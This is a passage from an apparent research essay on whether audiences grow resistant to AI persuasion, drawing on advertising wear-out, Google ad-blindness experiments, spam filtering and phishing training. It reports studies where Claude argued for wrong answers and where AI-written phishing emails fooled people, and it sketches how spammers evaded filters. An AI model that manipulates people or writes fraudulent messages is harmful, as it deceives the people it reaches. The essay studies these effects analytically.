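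Other studies had more contact but did not measure whether persuasion weakened with repetition. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes 12 advice sessions over three weeks, but it tracks people's satisfaction with their social lives and whether they acted on the advice. Kalla's eight-week field experiment did test persuasion, but its result is a total, which doesn't show whether the early arguments persuaded people more than the late ones. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had many repeat participants but did not estimate whether practice made the AI in particular less persuasive. Their follow-up found no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the original conversation, but that reflects the original effect fading rather than people becoming more resistant.

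### From one quiz to a whole population

Liu and colleagues found a decline between the first question and the tenth, whereas audience drift would appear on the first question. Researchers could repeat the quiz in 2028 with the same version of Claude and new participants. If compliance on the first question had fallen from 72% to 65%, people would have become harder to persuade before the quiz began. If it still started at 72% but then fell twice as fast, people would be quicker to give up on a bad adviser but just as easy to persuade at the outset. A benchmark with one conversation per person would miss this faster decline.

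People may also have learned to distrust only the chatbot they were talking to. A quiz taker who catches Claude inventing a fact about Darwin might distrust it for the next five questions but trust it again the following week, or trust a different chatbot straight away. A half-hour session is too short to show whether the suspicion lasts. Advertising researchers have spent much longer studying how people tire of a message, and they too distinguish between people who have seen it many times and a change in the public as a whole.

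Extending the trend line beyond the quiz gives an implausible result. At 1 point per question, Claude's lead over humans would disappear by question 14, and all of its influence would be gone by question 23. By February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, many participants had probably exchanged far more than 23 messages with chatbots, yet Claude still began 13 points ahead of the human persuaders. In the trial of the LLMimic tutorial, people's previous use of AI had almost no relation to whether a chatbot persuaded them. Years of ordinary chatbot use therefore do not seem to reduce persuasion the way a few minutes of the quiz did.

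One likely reason is that the quiz made Claude argue for the wrong answer on about half the questions, which ordinary chatbots don't do, so distrust was a sensible response. Someone whose chatbot usually gives good advice has reason to trust it more over time, as participants in the five-day study did. If most people's experience is like that, they may be more trusting in a 2028 persuasion test than people were in 2025, and the same model would score higher.

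## What does advertising show about audiences that tire of a message?

People tire of an advertisement when they see it too often, but its effect can recover after a pause, and the advertiser can always make a new one. A loss of trust in a whole channel, such as search advertising or chatbots, is more serious for persuasion benchmarks, because new wording doesn't repair it. In experiments at Google, people learned about a channel over a few months, becoming less willing to click on search advertisements after seeing poor ones and more willing after seeing good ones.

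### Advertisements, formats and channels

Suppose a bank shows the same television commercial every evening, and after a few weeks regular viewers stop paying attention. This is wear-out, the decline in a message's effect as the same people see it repeatedly. Wear-out doesn't affect someone seeing the commercial for the first time.

A format can also lose its novelty. The first commercial with a talking animal gets attention because it is unusual. Once dozens of firms have copied the idea, a new talking-animal commercial seems ordinary, even to people seeing it for the first time.

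People can also change how they respond to a whole channel. If most marketing emails are useless, people may stop opening them, including the first one a bank ever sends.

A persuasion test that recruits new participants each year avoids the wear-out of individual messages, because those people haven't seen the model's messages before. But they have read plenty of other AI-written text. If they trust chatbots less as a result, the same model will score lower, which is audience drift. An old model's score would also fall if its format had gone stale, but a new model could avoid that by writing in a different style.

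### How repetition wears out an advertisement

The usual explanation of wear-out has two stages. At first, repetition helps because people take in details they missed, and the message becomes familiar and easier to follow. Later they have nothing left to learn from it, so they get bored, and some think of objections. The message's persuasive effect therefore rises with repetition and then declines.

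Schmidt and Eisend (2015), in *Advertising Repetition*, pooled earlier research to find how many exposures to an advertisement produce the most favourable attitudes. In experiments, attitudes peaked after about ten exposures. Memory of the advertisement improved steadily and did not level off before the eighth exposure. Participants in such experiments usually have to look at the advertisements, whereas people at home can leave the room, so a real campaign may peak at a different point.

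The peak also depends on the audience and the schedule. According to *Want to get your brand 'on top of mind'?*, a summary of the same research on the marketing website NewNeuroMarketing, repetition improves attitudes more when people are not very involved and the exposures are spaced out. A 14-minute conversation about government policy demands much more involvement than a lemonade advertisement, so ten exposures is probably a poor guide to how many such conversations people would tolerate.

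Claude's influence declined over the ten-question quiz, with no sign of an early benefit from repetition. But Claude made a new argument on each question, so people could not have been tiring of a repeated message.

Researchers have disagreed about how regular wear-out is. In *Advertising Wearin and Wearout*, Blair and Rabuck (1998) reported that ten studies with 500 observations supported their earlier findings on how a commercial's selling power develops and declines. Both worked for a company that tests advertisements, and they presented the results partly as evidence that testing works. Stewart, in *Advertising Wearout*, explains their view that an advertisement's initial persuasiveness and airtime determine its decline. He contrasts this with a paper by Scott and Solomon from the same year, which agreed that wear-out happens but seemed to reach very different conclusions.

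Blair and Rabuck also examined how other commercials for the same brand affect the wear-out of a given one. This matters for AI because even if a campaign uses it to write every voter a new message, each message still promotes the same candidate. People may tire of the campaign even if they never read the same sentence twice.

### Why advertisers take breaks

An advertiser with a fixed budget can spread it evenly over the year or spend it in bursts, known as pulsing. Naik, Mantrala and Sawyer (1998), in *Planning Media Schedules in the Presence of Dynamic Advertising Quality*, began with the puzzle of why pulsing was very common when earlier theory had found even spending best in nearly all situations.

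Their explanation is that an advertisement's effectiveness falls while it runs and recovers during a pause. It falls because people see the advertisement too often (repetition wear-out) and because it loses force over time, however often they see it (copy wear-out). During a pause, people forget the details, so the advertisement seems fresher when it returns.

In simplified form, let $q$ be the advertisement's effectiveness, where 1 means completely fresh. While it runs, its effectiveness a week later is

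$$q_{\text{next}} = q\,(1 - c - w u)$$

and during a pause it is

$$q_{\text{next}} = q + r\,(1 - q)$$

Here $u$ is the amount of advertising that week, $w$ is the strength of repetition wear-out, $c$ is the rate of copy wear-out and $r$ is the rate of recovery. If the two kinds of wear-out together remove 10% of the remaining effectiveness each week, a fresh advertisement falls from 1 to 0.43 in eight weeks. If each week of a pause restores 10% of what is missing, eight weeks off bring it back to about 0.75. (These rates are invented.)

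An advertiser can therefore do better by pausing an advertisement when it weakens and waiting for it to recover. *An Aggregate Advertising Pulsing Model with Wearout Effects*, from 1992, also concluded that wear-out makes spending in bursts better than spending evenly.

Under the model, a break from a chatbot's arguments could help show whether people are bored with them or distrust them. If people are merely bored, a few months without the arguments should restore much of the effect. Distrust may last longer. The South Korean third graders who took a lesson on advertising stayed sceptical after they had forgotten what it taught them, which suggests that forgetting would not necessarily make people trust a chatbot again.

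### When a format stops being new

Software companies often see a new feature attract attention that soon disappears. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe in *Novelty and Primacy* how Microsoft handles this problem in experiments that randomly assign users to an old or new version of a product. They call the early burst of interest a novelty effect. In the opposite case, a primacy effect, people use a feature more as they get used to it.

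Sadeghi and colleagues describe an experiment on the msn.com homepage that replaced a button for the email site Outlook.com with one that opened a mail app. Clicks rose by 28% on that button and 27% on the one next to it. The increase shrank rapidly from day to day, though a company might have taken it as a success at first. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people clicked because they expected the old website, and tried the neighbouring button to see whether it was broken too. People stopped once they had learned what the new button did. Microsoft ended the experiment early to avoid annoying users.

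The example is a reason to be cautious about marketing companies' claims that AI-written notifications hold people's attention longer than human-written ones. People may click more because the messages are new to them, or even because they are confused. A convincing test would randomly assign people to AI-written or human-written notifications for months, send both groups equally varied messages, and include people who unsubscribe in the results.

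Dropouts can also distort the trend. In Microsoft's data, the people with five days of exposure to a new feature were probably its keenest users. Their response on the fifth day may differ from the average response on the first only because less interested people have left, even if nobody has changed. Several of the longer chatbot studies have the same weakness.

Persuasion scores could also include a novelty effect. In 2023, a long conversation with a chatbot that could offer facts on almost any subject was new to most people, and some of the chatbot's influence may have come from surprise. A primacy effect is just as possible. As people learn how to question a chatbot and which subjects it handles well, they may get more useful answers and find it more convincing.

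### How Google measured what users had learned

Google earns money when people click on the ads beside its search results. Showing more ads usually brings more money at first, but people may learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this "ads blindness", and they call the opposite change, in which people become more willing to click, "sightedness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how they measured both.

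It is hard to measure learning by simply showing one group more advertisements for several months and comparing its click rate with a control group's, because the two groups see different pages. The extra advertisements may be less relevant, so people would click on a smaller share of them from the first day, before they had learned anything. This immediate effect also varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine. Hohnhold and colleagues found those variations basically impossible to remove with statistical adjustments, because they could be larger than the effect of learning.

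They solved the problem by changing the experiment instead:

1. Both groups see the same pages for a while, to check that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group sees the new arrangement of advertisements and the other sees the usual one.
3. Both groups then see the same pages again.

Any difference in the last period must come from what people experienced during the second, because nothing else now separates the groups. Suppose that the control group clicks on 10 of every 100 advertisements during the three months, while the group with more advertisements clicks on 7. When both groups go back to identical pages, the figures are 10 and 9.5. Only half a click of the original three-click gap reflects learning. (The numbers are invented.)

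This method gives no result until the three months are over, so the researchers added another comparison. Every day they took a fresh random set of users from a large pool that normally saw the usual pages, and showed them the new arrangement for that day only. They compared this set with the people who had been seeing the new arrangement for weeks. Both saw the same kind of page that day, but they had different histories:

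$$\text{learned effect} = \text{clicks of long-exposed users} - \text{clicks of newly exposed users}$$

Sadeghi and colleagues propose a simpler method for Microsoft, which runs more than a thousand experiments a month. The method compares the gap between the ordinary treatment and control groups at the start with the gap later on, and counts the change as learning. It needs no extra groups and detects small changes more easily. However, if the new version works better at Christmas, the method can count that seasonal effect as learning.

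### Good advertisements and bad ones

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of Google's advertisements. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level and then settled there. The curves had roughly the form

$$L(t) = L_{\infty}\,(1 - e^{-kt})$$

where $L(t)$ is the learned change after time $t$, $L_{\infty}$ is the level at which it settles and $k$ is the speed of learning. The same speed fitted all ten cases reasonably well. If half the change takes four weeks, for example, three quarters of it takes eight weeks and seven eighths takes twelve.

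This kind of curve seems a better guide to the distant future than the quiz's straight-line decline, because people learning how reliable a source is have less left to learn over time. If distrust of chatbots followed the same course, persuasion scores would drop and then level off, possibly well above zero.

The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), reports that whether people learned to click on advertisements more or less depended mainly on how relevant they had found earlier advertisements and how good the linked websites were. Google used these findings to give quality more weight in deciding which advertisements to show. It also cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search by about half over two years, and reported that both users and the business benefited.

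*Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (Gwern, 2017) quotes the paper's account of one step in that reduction, which Google extended to another tenth of its traffic each week for ten weeks. In every group, the share of advertisements that people clicked on jumped at once, because the remaining ones were better. The share then kept rising, and it was higher in groups that had started earlier. Gwern reads the paper's graph as showing a total rise of at most 20%.

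These results are limited as evidence about persuasion. A click shows interest in an advertisement, but not that anyone changed their mind. The measurements also describe whole groups, so they don't show whether everyone became slightly more wary or a few people stopped clicking altogether. Google also identified people by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser and that people can delete. The researchers thought any resulting bias was unlikely to follow advertisement quality so closely.

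Even so, the experiments show that a large audience can learn about a channel within months, and that one bad advertisement can reduce clicks on other advertisers' ads. A chatbot that deceives people could similarly reduce the influence of honest ones. Good advertisements can also increase clicks on other ads, which is consistent with the five-day chatbot study, where people became more willing to take advice.

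### Why people click less on banners

The share of people who click on banner advertisements, the rectangular ones on web pages, is a small fraction of what it was in the mid-1990s. The popular explanation is banner blindness, meaning that people learned to ignore the ads, and it's probably partly right. But banners were also new on the early web and had a small, curious audience, and both conditions soon changed.

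Other changes could have lowered the average click rate without anyone learning to ignore advertisements. Suppose a website has one banner at the top of each page, and 2% of visitors click on it. The owner adds another at the bottom, where only 0.4% click. The average click rate falls from 2% to 1.2%, although people respond to the first banner as before. The average could also have fallen because websites added advertisements on less suitable subjects, and because many people now read pages on small phone screens. Ad-blocking software has probably raised the average by removing people who would never have clicked.

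AI persuasion could produce the same confusion. As AI-written messages become cheaper, campaigns will send them to more people who have little interest in the subject. The average effect per message would then fall even if each person were as easy to persuade as before. A benchmark with a fixed task and comparable participants avoids this problem, which is one reason to prefer it to real campaigns' results.

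Some people respond to too much advertising by leaving. Between January and October 2017, Gwern showed or hid banner advertisements on his website in random two-day blocks, and estimated that showing them to everyone would cut traffic by about 14%. He also describes an experiment in which the music service Pandora randomly assigned 34 million listeners to different amounts of advertising for 21 months. One extra advertisement per hour reduced listening time by about 2%. Shorter listening per day accounted for 18% of that loss, and the rest came from people who listened on fewer days or had stopped using Pandora.

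Google's researchers, by contrast, found no statistically significant effect of this kind on how many people used its search engine or how many tasks they brought to it. They suspected this was because of their focus on quality, and noted that experiments on other websites had found effects on overall use.

Persuasion tests would miss most of this resistance, because they pay people to finish the conversation. If people mainly respond to pushy chatbots by closing the window, the benchmark score could stay the same while AI persuasion in daily life becomes much weaker. To measure the change, a test would have to let people leave without losing their payment and still include them in the average.

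### Has advertising as a whole become weaker?

One might expect more than a century of mass advertising to have made people largely immune to it. Economists measure advertising's effect on sales with the advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that goes with a 1% change in advertising. If the elasticity is 0.12, a company that advertises 10% more can expect about 1.2% more sales.

The evidence on whether advertising elasticity has changed over time is contradictory. A review by Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch (2011) found that it had fallen. A working version of the same review, *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (2011), covered 872 estimates from 57 studies and found it relatively stable between 1964 and 2004. Both versions reported an average short-term elasticity of 0.12. Because the two versions disagree about the trend, it is too uncertain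 to support a theory about how the public learns.

Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, found no decline in advertising's effectiveness and concluded that, if anything, it has increased. Internet advertising, the newest kind they studied, had the highest elasticity, which could reflect better targeting or the novelty of the medium. These findings don't show that any one advertisement would work better now than it did decades ago.

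Korkames and colleagues estimate a much smaller average effect of advertising than earlier studies did. Researchers are more likely to publish results that show advertising works, and imprecise studies more often produce such results by chance. A simple average of the published estimates therefore exaggerates the effect. Using the earlier method on a sample of 538 estimates, Korkames and colleagues got a short-term elasticity of 0.09. After correcting for selective publication, they got 0.0008 for the short term and 0.03 for the long term. The Marketing Science Institute's research summary *How Well Do TV Ads Really Work?* also reports that television advertising works less well than the published literature suggests.

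| Review | Average short-term elasticity |
|---|---|
| Assmus, Farley and Lehmann (1984) | 0.22 |
| Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch (2011) | 0.12 |
| Korkames and colleagues (2025) | 0.0008 |

Korkames and colleagues attribute the fall in these averages mainly to better methods, although a plot of the averages by year would suggest that people had almost stopped responding to advertisements. Averages from AI persuasion research could easily mislead in the same way. If later studies have stricter control groups and journals publish more failures, the average published effect will shrink whether or not the audience has changed.

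Elasticity describes what happens when a company advertises slightly more or less than it already does, so a small elasticity doesn't mean that advertising is useless. A sensible company keeps increasing its advertising until more would hardly pay for itself, so the last 1% may achieve very little even if stopping altogether would be a disaster.

The long-term figures also combine what audiences have learned with how advertisers have responded. If people learned to resist the commercials of 1970, companies had decades to replace them. Elasticity could therefore stay stable even if the old commercials would no longer persuade anyone today. Similarly, steady scores for each year's new AI models could hide a decline in the scores of older ones.

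### What works from one election to the next

Political campaigns would benefit from knowing which kinds of message reliably persuade. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) examined 146 experiments that American campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had the company's complete archive, including the failures, so selective publication could not inflate the results as it had in research on elasticities.

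Some advertisements were more persuasive than others, but common theories about what makes an advertisement work did little to predict which ones. The theories' accuracy also depended on the context, so copying a formula from the previous election was risky, and testing the new advertisements was more useful.

This could have happened because voters learned to resist the tactics that worked in 2018, but there are simpler explanations. The 2018 elections were midterms, while the 2020 election was a presidential one held during a pandemic. The candidates, the issues and what voters already knew about them had all changed. With only two elections to compare, nobody can separate these influences.

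A persuasion benchmark faces the same difficulty. If the link between factual claims and persuasion found in the 2026 British experiments had weakened by 2028, one reason might be that people had grown suspicious of long lists of facts. Another might be that the ten policy proposals had become so familiar that few of the facts were new, which would lower the score without making people more resistant to AI.

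### How far does the comparison extend to AI?

Wear-out from repetition depends on a fixed message, but a chatbot can write a new argument for every person and occasion. It can also respond to the objections people think of when they tire of an advertisement, and offer new information when they have heard enough of the old. New information may be especially valuable, because Korkames and colleagues found that advertising worked better for products in their growth phase than for mature ones, which they link to advertising's role in informing people. A chatbot with a large stock of facts could keep informing people for longer than a 30-second commercial can.

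Models still have habits, such as the rhetorical patterns that Claude and DeepSeek repeated in the quiz. Millions of people talk to the same few models, so a whole population can tire of a model's habits, which could not happen with one salesperson's. Developers can train a model to write differently, just as advertisers replace a stale commercial. Loss of novelty would then be a recurring but temporary problem for persuaders, and would lower old models' scores more than new models' scores.

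Changing the style does not help if people have learned to distrust chatbots in general. In this respect, the Google experiments are advertising's closest parallel to audience drift. They also support the earlier point that resistance could grow or shrink, depending on whether people have good or bad experiences with chatbots.

People may learn about AI text more slowly than about search advertisements. Google labels its advertisements, so people know which results to blame when a website disappoints them, but most readers can't reliably recognise AI-written text and may blame a bad article on its supposed human author. People who click on an advertisement also find out within seconds whether it was useful, but someone who accepts a chatbot's argument about housing policy may never find out whether it was right.

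For these reasons, drift is likely to appear first where people know they are dealing with a chatbot and can soon check its claims, as in customer service or shopping. A benchmark based on conversations with an openly identified chatbot might lose its meaning while one based on unlabelled articles changed little, even if the same model wrote the text for both.

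## What does the history of spam show about who learns to resist?

Software did more than readers to contain email spam. Most people could recognise spam from the start, but spammers still made money from the few who responded. Filters then hid most of it from everyone, including people who would have fallen for it. Employers later trained their staff to spot fraudulent emails, but the training barely helped.

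Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels fall below 50% for the first time in 12 years* (2015) reports that spam made up less than half of email traffic in a count by the security company Symantec. Virus Bulletin warns that different methods give very different figures, but infers from the decline that the volume of spam had fallen at least fourfold in a few years. Filters don't explain the whole drop, because companies and police had also shut down some of the networks that sent spam.

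People's inboxes contained a much smaller share of spam than email traffic as a whole. Google wrote in the same month that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox. If half of someone's incoming mail is spam, a filter has to stop about 999 of every 1,000 spam messages to get the share that low. This calculation is rough because the two figures describe different sets of mail, but it shows how much spam filters removed before anyone read it.

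### From hand-written rules to word probabilities

The first spam filters followed rules that people wrote by hand, such as "delete anything with FREE! in the subject line". The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) reports that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his other mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more of the messages he wanted. Users also had to keep rewriting their rules as spam changed.

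Sahami, Dumais and colleagues had already tried a different approach in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998). Their program used messages that people had sorted into junk and legitimate mail to calculate how strongly each word pointed to one or the other. They added about 35 suspicious phrases and 20 other clues, such as the time a message arrived, since most junk came at night. Blocking a legitimate message is worse than letting junk through, so the program rejected a message only if the calculated probability of junk was above 99.9%.

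On a test set of 251 messages, the full version caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked no legitimate mail. When Sahami and colleagues then tried the method on one person's mail for a week, it caught only 36 of 45 junk messages, or 80%, and flagged three legitimate ones, including one that began "Check out this spam..." and contained forwarded junk. One week of one person's mail is a small sample, but it includes the legitimate messages that people read once and delete. The earlier test messages came from saved folders, which leave those out.

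Graham's simpler version made the method popular. In an interview with Haskins, he said that he hadn't invented the idea, only a variant that worked well and was easy to build. His filter picked the fifteen most telling words in a message and combined their probabilities. With two words, the calculation is

$$P(\text{spam}) = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that a message containing each word is spam. In Graham's mail, these were 0.97 for "sex" and 0.99 for "sexy". A message with both words therefore scored

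$$\frac{0.97 \times 0.99}{0.97 \times 0.99 + 0.03 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9997$$

Graham treated any message scoring above 0.9 as spam, so the filter would reject this one. But he often wrote about programming, and in his mail the names of the programming languages "perl" and "python" each had a spam probability of 0.01. If the message also contained those two words, its score would fall to about 0.25 and it would reach his inbox. A spammer who knew which words Graham's friends used could get past his filter, but would need different words to get past another person's.

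The filter depended on readers' judgement. Graham wanted every email program to have a "delete-as-spam" button, so that each person's decisions would keep updating their own filter. This worked because people could already recognise spam easily, and the software learned from their decisions to catch it before they opened their mail.

### Judging the sender

A filter can also judge a message by the computer that sent it. Mail providers use blacklists of internet addresses that have sent messages to bait accounts, which nobody uses for real mail. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) checked one such list while studying Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Of 40,864 Storm computers, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of these were already on it before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam. Of those added later, half were listed within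 an hour and a half.

Blacklists had helped to create such networks. Spammers could no longer rely on their own machines, so they sent messages through other people's. Some mail systems did not use blacklists effectively, and Kanich and colleagues found many small ones that seemed to have no working defence against spam.

Large email providers later filtered spam by combining the sender's record, the message's wording and reports from millions of users. By 2015 Google was using a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain, to spot spam that resembled wanted mail. These filters protected people who had never learned anything about spam, because one user's report could help block the message for everyone else.

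### Spammers wrote for the filter

Some of the change in spam came from topics going in and out of fashion, as Fawcett explained in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003). In an archive of spam from 2002, words from one "Nigerian" money scam became common in a single week, and "christmas" surged late in the year. In April 2003, spammers advertised playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" so heavily that the *New York Times* reported on it. The campaign soon ended, and most of the words that had identified it became less useful for detecting spam.

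Spammers also changed their messages to defeat the filters. They broke up words with punctuation ("v.ia.g.ra"), hid meaningless code inside them, and padded messages with ordinary English. People could still read the messages. Style cues that give away AI writing, such as "delve", stop working in a similar way, but in that case writers were also trying to get past human readers. Spammers were mostly trying to get past software, and some of their tricks must have made the messages look less trustworthy to people.

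*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) simulated this contest with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. A word-probability filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. The filter missed all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 harmless words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

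The filter's success rate of about 80% was accurate for the original messages but was no guide to how it would perform on the altered ones. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipated the spammer's changes, and it missed 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms. These results probably overstate what such a filter could do in practice, since the simulation assumed that each side knew the other's costs and methods.

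In a longer simulation, the contest between spammers and the filter never settled. Spammers added innocent-looking words, which then became signs of spam. When spammers dropped those words, they looked innocent again, and spammers went back to using them. Retraining a filter on recent mail is therefore not enough, because the spammers' next change depends on what the filter has just learned to block.

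Real spam kept changing over a much longer period. Wang and colleagues (2014) analysed about 15 years of messages collected through bait accounts, including their topics and routes across the internet. They concluded that the spam business was "not dying but more capricious".

Measurements of resistance to AI could have the same problem. A test in 2028 that reused chatbot messages from 2026 could show that people had learned to resist those messages, but not how well they resist newer models. Fawcett gives another reason for caution about old collections. The proportion of spam in researchers' data ranged from 16.6% to 88.2%, and a filter that is best at one proportion may not be best at another.

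### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million messages

Few people bought anything from spam, but it's hard to tell how much of that was due to their own good sense. Kanich and colleagues measured the response by secretly joining the Storm network and changing the links in some of the messages it was already sending, so that they led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. One campaign sold medicines. Another told recipients they had an electronic postcard and tried to get them to run a program, which in the real version would have hijacked their computers.

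| | Pharmacy campaign | Postcard campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

The pharmacy campaign made one sale for every 12.4 million messages. Mail servers accepted fewer than a quarter of the messages. Filters then removed an unknown share of those, and readers ignored or deleted most of what remained.

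Because that share is unknown, the number of visits doesn't show how resistant the readers were. To take two invented filter rates, if filters let through one in every thousand accepted messages, about 83,000 reached an inbox, and there was one visit for every eight of them. If filters let through one in ten, there was one visit for every 790. The same number of visits would therefore fit a surprisingly gullible public in the first case and a fairly wary one in the second.

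Differences between countries are just as hard to interpret. Response rates were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States. Most countries with higher response rates to one campaign also had higher rates to the other, so Kanich and colleagues doubted that interest in particular products was the reason. They suggested that countries with lower rates might have better filters or better-informed users, but they could not separate the two explanations with their data.

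The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers estimated they had seen about 1.5% of the network, which put the whole campaign's revenue at around $7,000 a day. Revenue was higher on days when the campaign was active, and at that rate it would bring in about $3.5 million a year. Profits were less certain. Hiring someone to send 350 million messages would have cost more than $25,000, far more than these sales would have earned, so the researchers suspected that Storm's operators were selling the medicines themselves. They warned strongly against applying their response rates to other campaigns.

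Graham hoped that good enough filters would make spammers give up. He also thought filters would force them to replace exciting sales pitches with bland ones that fewer people would answer. Spammers didn't give up, partly because sending another million messages cost them so little. The introduction to an extract from Brunton's *Spam* in *Scientific American* describes the scientists who fought spammers as losing constantly. That is a reasonable view of the effort to stop people sending spam, but most people now find little of it in their inboxes.

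### Why a scammer may want sceptics to ignore him

Some scammers tell a story so implausible that it seems like a mistake. They claim to be writing from Nigeria about a stolen fortune, although many people now associate Nigeria with this kind of scam. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that the implausible story helps the scammer.

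The first email costs almost nothing to send, but everyone who replies takes up the scammer's time, often over many messages. That time is wasted on people who become suspicious and never pay. A ridiculous story puts them off at the start, so most of those who reply might go on to send money.

Suppose each correspondence costs the scammer $20 of work and each victim pays $1,000. A plausible email gets 1,000 replies and 10 victims, and an absurd one gets 100 replies and 8 victims. (These numbers are invented.)

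| Cost of each correspondence | Profit from the plausible email | Profit from the absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$10,000 | $6,000 |
| $0.10 | $9,900 | $7,990 |

The absurd email is the better choice for a scammer when a person has to write the replies. The scammer wanted few people to respond, so the low response rate doesn't show that the public is wary.

The second row shows what could change if a language model wrote the replies. Herley's argument depends on correspondence being costly, and he notes that when attacks cost nothing, attacking everyone is profitable. Cheap AI correspondence would remove the reason to put off sceptics, so scammers might switch to plausible stories. Having learned to recognise Nigerian prince emails would not help people spot those.

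Herley's theory also shows how protecting some people can help others. Attacking everyone pays only if the share of people who would become victims, $d$, is high enough:

$$d > \frac{C}{G + C}$$

Here $C$ is the cost of an attack and $G$ is the net gain from a successful one. If the gain is 99 times the cost, at least 1% of people must be potential victims for a scammer to break even by attacking everyone. Below that level, he has to pick his targets, and he will miss many people he could have cheated. In one of Herley's examples, a tenfold fall in the share of potential victims cuts the number he can profitably cheat by a factor of 1,000. The protection people get from potential victims being rare shrinks as $C$ approaches zero.

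Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley counted the emails scammers send but had no data on which ones succeed. Beginners may be copying a famous format that rarely works, while a few skilled scammers make more money with other stories. Herley offers a good explanation of how an implausible email could make money, but he did not show that such emails do.

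Spam and scams show that a low average response can hide serious harm to a small group. Imagine a persuasion test in which 2% of people shift their views by 50 points and everyone else shifts by 10. The average effect is 10.8 points. A few years later, the other 98% have become wary and shift by only 2 points, but the 2% haven't changed. The average has fallen by more than 70%, to about 3 points, so a safety threshold based on it would miss the most susceptible people, who are no safer than before.

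### Can training teach people to spot fraud?

Phishing provides a more direct test of whether people learn. A phishing email is a fraudulent message that tries to get someone to click a harmful link or give away a password. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Two large trials measured whether this training works.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Lessons shown to employees after they clicked on a phishing email did not make them more resistant. The lessons seemed to make some employees more likely to fall for later emails, perhaps because they gave them a false sense of security.

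*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation received ten simulated phishing emails over eight months. Employees assigned lessons fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who weren't. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than others. What the email said mattered much more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, compared with about 31% for a message about changes to the holiday policy.

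Most employees spent less than a minute on the lessons, so the trial is better evidence about training as employers provide it than about what people could learn with effort. The Czech participants who learned to recognise AI-written text were concentrating on that task and saw the correct answer after every attempt. An employee with a full inbox is concentrating on other work, and good filters leave her few real phishing emails to practise on.

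Lain and colleagues found that warnings attached to suspicious emails did make people less likely to fall for them. This fits the earlier finding that people resist a chatbot better when they know it is meant to persuade them. The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious messages, and enough of them used it, month after month, to identify new phishing campaigns quickly. A small number of alert people could therefore protect colleagues who would have clicked, if someone acted on their reports.

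AI can now write phishing emails that work as well as those by human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 people. Personalised emails that AI wrote and sent without human help got 54% of recipients to click, as did emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails. In a separate detection test, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones. The samples were small and the models are now two years old, but the results suggest that software may detect a fraudulent AI-written email even when most readers don't, which would fit the history of spam.

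### Spam is unwanted, but people choose chatbots

The comparison with spam works best for AI messages that nobody asked for, such as phishing emails, bulk political texts and comments from fake accounts. These pass through email providers, phone companies or social networks, which can block a sender without judging every argument. A model can word each message differently, but the Storm botnet's software already did that in 2008, and blacklists still caught most of the computers sending the messages.

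People usually start a conversation with a chatbot themselves, often because they want its advice. A filter that blocked the conversation would override their choice. Individual passages would also be hard to block, because a biased recommendation can appear among several useful ones, and the sender is a company the user has decided to trust.

Filters also relied on people pressing the "spam" button, but most people don't notice when a chatbot is trying to sell them something. Without reliable reports from users, developers would need another way to decide what counts as manipulation, such as paying trained reviewers or comparing a chatbot's statements with independent sources. Both are slower than counting clicks. And if the company that runs the chatbot profits from the persuasion, it has less reason to filter it than an email provider has to filter spam.

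Mistakes by a filter for AI persuasion would also do harm. A spam filter that hides a genuine email has clearly made an error, and the recipient can correct it if she finds it. If a filter hid a chatbot's strong argument for a vaccine or a tax, people might disagree about whether that was protection or censorship.

Resistance to AI persuasion could therefore develop differently for unsolicited messages and for conversations that people choose to have. Software could block most unsolicited AI messages without people becoming any harder to persuade, so benchmark scores would stay the same. Conversations that people choose may have no such filter, so how far people are persuaded would depend more on what they learn and on how the developer trains the chatbot.

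## How can a change in the audience be told apart from a change in the model?

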